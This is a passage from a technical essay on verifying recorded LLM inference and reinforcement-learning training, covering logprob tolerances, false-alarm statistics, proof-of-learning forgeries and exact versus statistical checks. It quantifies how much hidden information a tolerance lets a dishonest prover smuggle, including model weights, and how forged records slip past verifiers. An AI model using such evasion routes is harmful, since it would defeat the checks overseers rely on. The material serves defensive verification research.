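A verifier needs one limit on the logprob difference at each token and another on the average difference. In the earlier near-tie between "know" and "have", a single bfloat16 rounding step moved the logprobs by about 0.06, so a verifier with a per-token limit of 0.05 would reject an honest rollout. The limit on the average can be much tighter because rounding errors mostly cancel. If they have random signs and a typical size of 0.01, their average over 10,000 tokens is about 0.0001. But a few large changes barely move the average,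 so the verifier still needs the per-token limit to catch them.

A reward should match exactly if a fixed program computes it from the recorded text, for instance by comparing the final answer with the known solution. A difference then means the record or the program is wrong. Coding tests with a time limit are an exception, and so are rewards from a second model, whose logits also contain noise. Tolerating even a few wrong rewards would be risky, because in the earlier example with four rollouts, one changed reward altered all four advantages and reversed the sign of one.

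### False alarms add up

A test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate flags about 100 of 10,000 honest batches. Suppose another ten batches are dishonest and the test catches all of them. Only ten of the 110 alarms are then real, so an accusation based on the test alone would be wrong 91 percent of the time.

The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with every check. If each check has a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one is 63 percent after 100 independent checks and over 99 percent after 500. To keep that chance at 1 percent over 10,000 checks, the verifier would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a million per check. Confirming that rate directly would take about three million honest batches with no alarms.

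Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues avoid this with a test that accumulates evidence across responses. The evidence starts at 1, and after each response the verifier multiplies it by

E = 1 + λ(A − q).

Here A is 1 if the response contains a mismatch at a gap above a chosen size, and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest responses contain such a mismatch, and λ, which the verifier sets from earlier responses, determines how much each response changes the evidence. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a response with such a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and a response without one halves it. If at most 10 percent of honest responses contain one, the factor for honest responses averages at most 1, so they don't increase the evidence on average.

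The verifier raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, an honest run has at most a 0.5 percent chance of reaching that level, however long the monitoring continues. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5 percent for a faulty estimate of q, for a total of 1 percent. They calculate the evidence for seven gap sizes and average the results.

For each model, they drew 1,000 sequences of 250 honest responses, and the test never raised a false alarm. For comparison, they used the token classifier from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) and raised an alarm at the first token it rated as dangerous. This flagged at least 98 percent of the honest sequences. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine the ratings of many tokens.

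The 1 percent guarantee holds only if the prompts, the model and the inference setup stay as they were during calibration. In a reinforcement-learning run, the model changes at every step and rollouts often get longer, which gives each one more chances to mismatch. The verifier would have to recalibrate during the run with trusted rollouts from the current weights. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues calibrated with 250 responses per model, which is few compared with a training step of 4,000 rollouts. The low false-alarm rate also reduces sensitivity, and the test missed some deliberate changes whose effects were close to the noise in honest runs.

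### The freedom that a tolerance leaves

Wherever a verifier would accept more than one token, the prover can choose between them. The size of this freedom can be measured in bits. Karvonen and colleagues found that when tokens differ, there are typically only two or three alternatives. Suppose that 2 percent of positions allow three tokens. A choice among three is worth log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the average is

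0.02 × 1.58 ≈ 0.03 bits per token.

Over a billion tokens, this comes to about 32 million bits, or 4 megabytes. In a 10,000-token rollout, 200 such choices would allow more than 10⁹⁵ different texts. Not all would pass every test, because a prover who picked less favored tokens too often would raise the average score.

Four megabytes is very little compared with the 64 gigabytes of a 32-billion-parameter model, so the tolerance greatly slows anyone trying to smuggle a model out through its answers. Influencing training can take much less data. In the Django example, runs that diverged at a single word ended in success and failure, and that outcome determines whether training reinforces the text. A verifier worried about the training data should therefore care about the number of free choices in each rollout, even if their total in bits looks negligible.

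Rinberg and colleagues calculated such a limit from real text. They took the logarithm of the number of tokens their test would accept at each position and added up the results. The total is an upper bound, however the prover chooses among the accepted tokens. They used 500 chat prompts, answers of up to 500 tokens and four models. About 2 percent of the positions were undetermined despite the fixed seed, and their simplified model assumes two possible tokens at each. That gives 0.02 bits per token, or 2.5 megabytes per billion tokens.

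For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues report that the test left less than 0.5 percent of the text's capacity to carry hidden information. If full capacity means a free choice from the model's entire vocabulary, about 17 bits per token, 0.5 percent is nearly 0.09 bits per token. The measured bound would be looser than the simplified model. They expect real leakage to be well below the bound, but warn that someone could look for prompts with more undetermined positions than usual.

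The paper gives the false-positive rate for this result as below 10⁻² in one place and as 10⁻² percent in another. In a 10,000-token rollout, the first rate would mean up to 100 wrongly flagged tokens and the second would mean one. A verifier who wants to use the bound would have to measure the rate again.

### Weight distances in proof-of-learning

Verifiers of weight updates faced this problem before anyone applied it to rollouts. In proof-of-learning, the verifier repeats k training steps from saved weights and accepts if

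d(W′, W) ≤ δ,

where W′ is the recomputed set of weights, W is the recorded set, d is a distance and δ is the tolerance. Jia and colleagues wanted the check to work on different hardware, so δ had to be above zero. They recommended calibrating it beforehand, since it depends on the hardware, the model, the data, the training settings and k. As a rule of thumb, they suggested the average size of a few updates, and added that the law could prescribe an acceptable range.

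Setting the tolerance δ to the size of an average update is generous, because a record that leaves the weights unchanged would pass at any step whose update is smaller than δ.

Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed ways to forge records that pass. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce them in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. One never worked for either group. Another constructed weights so close together that every difference fell below the tolerance, δ, but it needed a large tolerance. One test let the model differ by 10 percent (δ = 0.1) after 100 steps (k = 100). When Fang and colleagues made both numbers ten times smaller, the method failed. The verifier sets both, so it could easily have prevented this attack.

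Fang and colleagues then found forgeries that worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation. They also showed that a prover could influence which updates the verifier checks, because the scheme selects the largest ones. All seven people who proposed the original scheme helped write this paper, which makes its criticism more convincing. Fang and colleagues concluded that choosing δ optimally requires a precise model of how noise affects training, and that nobody has one. As a partial remedy, they suggest comparing the direction of each update as well as its size.

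In reinforcement learning, the tolerance should also be set relative to the size of the update, since a single step moves the weights very little. Even a small tolerance can add up over many steps. An honest prover's rounding errors point in roughly random directions, so over 500 steps they typically add up to about √500, or 22, times the error of one step. A prover who used the whole tolerance in the same direction every time could move the weights 500 times as far as one step allows. This estimate ignores how training amplifies or dampens earlier changes, but it shows why the final weights can be unacceptable even if every step was within tolerance.

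*Training Witnesses*, the scheme that fingerprints every update and replays a random sample, largely avoids needing a distance threshold by replaying updates on the trainer's own machines. After the trainer commits to an update's results, a hash of the record so far determines whether that update is replayed, so the trainer can't know in advance. To replay an update, the system reruns the same compiled program and compares the fingerprint and full optimizer state with the committed ones. The proof that honest runs always pass assumes that a repeated update gives the same result, which on GPUs requires deterministic kernels.

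Liu and Sharma have to assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate the checking program. They protect it by obfuscating its code, which may be enough for a public leaderboard but would be unlikely to satisfy a rival state.

The 1 percent checking rate also suits pretraining better than reinforcement learning. If m updates are false, the chance of replaying at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^m, which is 63 percent for 100 false updates but only 1 percent for one. A reinforcement-learning run may have just 500 updates, so the system would replay about five. If 50 of the 500 were false, it would miss all 50 of them 61 percent of the time. Checking 10 percent of the updates would reduce the chance of missing them all to about 0.5 percent.

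### When more samples don't help

If a verifier's tolerance is wide enough to accept a dishonest result, collecting more data won't fix the problem. Alimoğlu demonstrated this in September 2026 with a language model that answered trivia questions. The verifier generated several new answers to a question and measured how far the recorded answer was from them in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score zero. It accepted the record if the median distance was at most 0.608.

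Alimoğlu tested this threshold on questions that were not used to set it. It accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. But it rejected only three of 29 confidently wrong answers to the right question when the verifier generated one fresh answer, and two of 29 when it generated five. One false answer reversed the order of two Civil War battles and scored only 0.115, because it was about the same subject and used similar words.

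The wrong answers had a median distance of 0.240, far below the threshold. Generating more answers makes the estimate of that distance more precise but doesn't raise it. Honest answers had a median distance of only 0.088, but the threshold was set seven times as high to accommodate the most variable questions.

Alimoğlu then calculated a separate threshold for every question from how much the verifier's fresh answers differed among themselves:

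threshold = μ + σ,

where μ is the average distance between those answers and σ is its standard deviation. The table compares this rule, using five fresh answers, with two fixed thresholds. Alimoğlu chose 0.437 afterwards, as the best fixed value that rejected no honest record.

| Recorded answer | Fixed at 0.608 | Fixed at 0.437 | Separate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, wrongly rejected | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
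| Confidently wrong, caught | 2 of 29 | 9 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| Wrong and tuned to the fixed threshold, caught | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Wrong and tuned to the separate threshold, caught | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The number of fresh answers still mattered for the separate threshold. With only three, the rule rejected three of the 15 honest records, because three distances are too few to estimate the spread reliably.

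These are small samples from one author, and distance in meaning is a much cruder measure than a comparison of logits. The title's claim that threshold choice, not sample size, is the limit also doesn't hold for every test. More tokens help Token-DiFR detect an FP8 cache, because the altered model's average score is higher. But they didn't help it detect the changed temperature after calibration on a pool of different GPUs, where the tolerance was the problem.

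A verifier could probably set a separate threshold for each rollout. It could rescore the rollout under several permitted conditions, such as different batch sizes or GPU counts, and compare the prover's result with the spread of those scores. A rollout with many near-ties between candidate words would then get a wider tolerance than one where the model was sure of nearly every word. Nobody seems to have tested this on training rollouts.

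### Exact equality or statistics

Karvonen and colleagues agree that exact comparison works when the model, software and hardware are fixed and the kernels are deterministic. But they expect statistical tests to remain necessary, because real services use several GPU types, custom kernels and different inference engines. Cankaya argues that a prover who records the right conditions "removes any plausible deniability" about the rounding, so each check either passes or fails. He thinks statistical tests can limit a prover's hidden choices but never eliminate them.

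Karvonen and colleagues disagree with Cankaya mostly about which situations matter. They had in mind customers who compare independent companies, while Cankaya is concerned with rival states that could make record-keeping a condition of an agreement.

| | Exact equality | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's hardware | same GPU type, or an emulator | any type included in the calibration |
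| Prover's record | everything that affects rounding | tokens and seed, or saved activations |
| Kernels | no unordered atomic additions | any |
| Honest mismatch | points to a missing detail or a fault | expected at a known rate |
| Freedom left to the prover | settings it can still choose before or during the run | those settings and near-ties |

The earlier arithmetic of random draws also shows how much exactness is worth. If a share p of all records is false, k checks draw at least one false record with probability

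1 − (1 − p)^k.

In Cankaya's example, the share of false records, p, is 0.001 and the number of records checked, k, is 3,200, which gives about a 96 percent chance of checking at least one false record. The total number of records doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than k. Checking 32,000 records gives the same chance when only one record in 10,000 is false.

If the test detects only half of the false records in the sample, the chance of catching at least one in the first example falls to about 80 percent. A statistical test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would also flag about 32 honest records in the sample, which contains just over three false ones on average. An exact test would flag only the false records if the prover's log is complete, but an incomplete log can make an honest developer fail.

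A training run of 500 steps with 4,000 rollouts each produces two million rollouts, so 0.1 percent is 2,000 false rollouts. If only four were false, the same 3,200 checks would have a 0.6 percent chance of including any of them. Neither kind of test can detect a false rollout that isn't checked, so a verifier who worries that a few false rollouts could be decisive needs to check a much larger share.

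Exact checking of rollouts looks achievable now if the developer prepares before the run by fixing seeds with an agreed rule and either keeping complete logs or using batch-invariant kernels. Cankaya's evidence covers only inference, however, and checking the weight updates exactly also requires deterministic backward kernels. Statistical tests are better for runs that have already finished without such logs, for volunteers with mixed hardware, and for verifiers who can't get the prover's type of GPU.

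A verifier can also combine the two by rescoring many rollouts with little compute, then replaying the flagged ones exactly before accusing anyone. In the example with 3,200 checks, that means about 35 exact replays. The verifier should also replay some randomly chosen rollouts that passed the first test, because a prover who exploits only near-ties would rarely be flagged.
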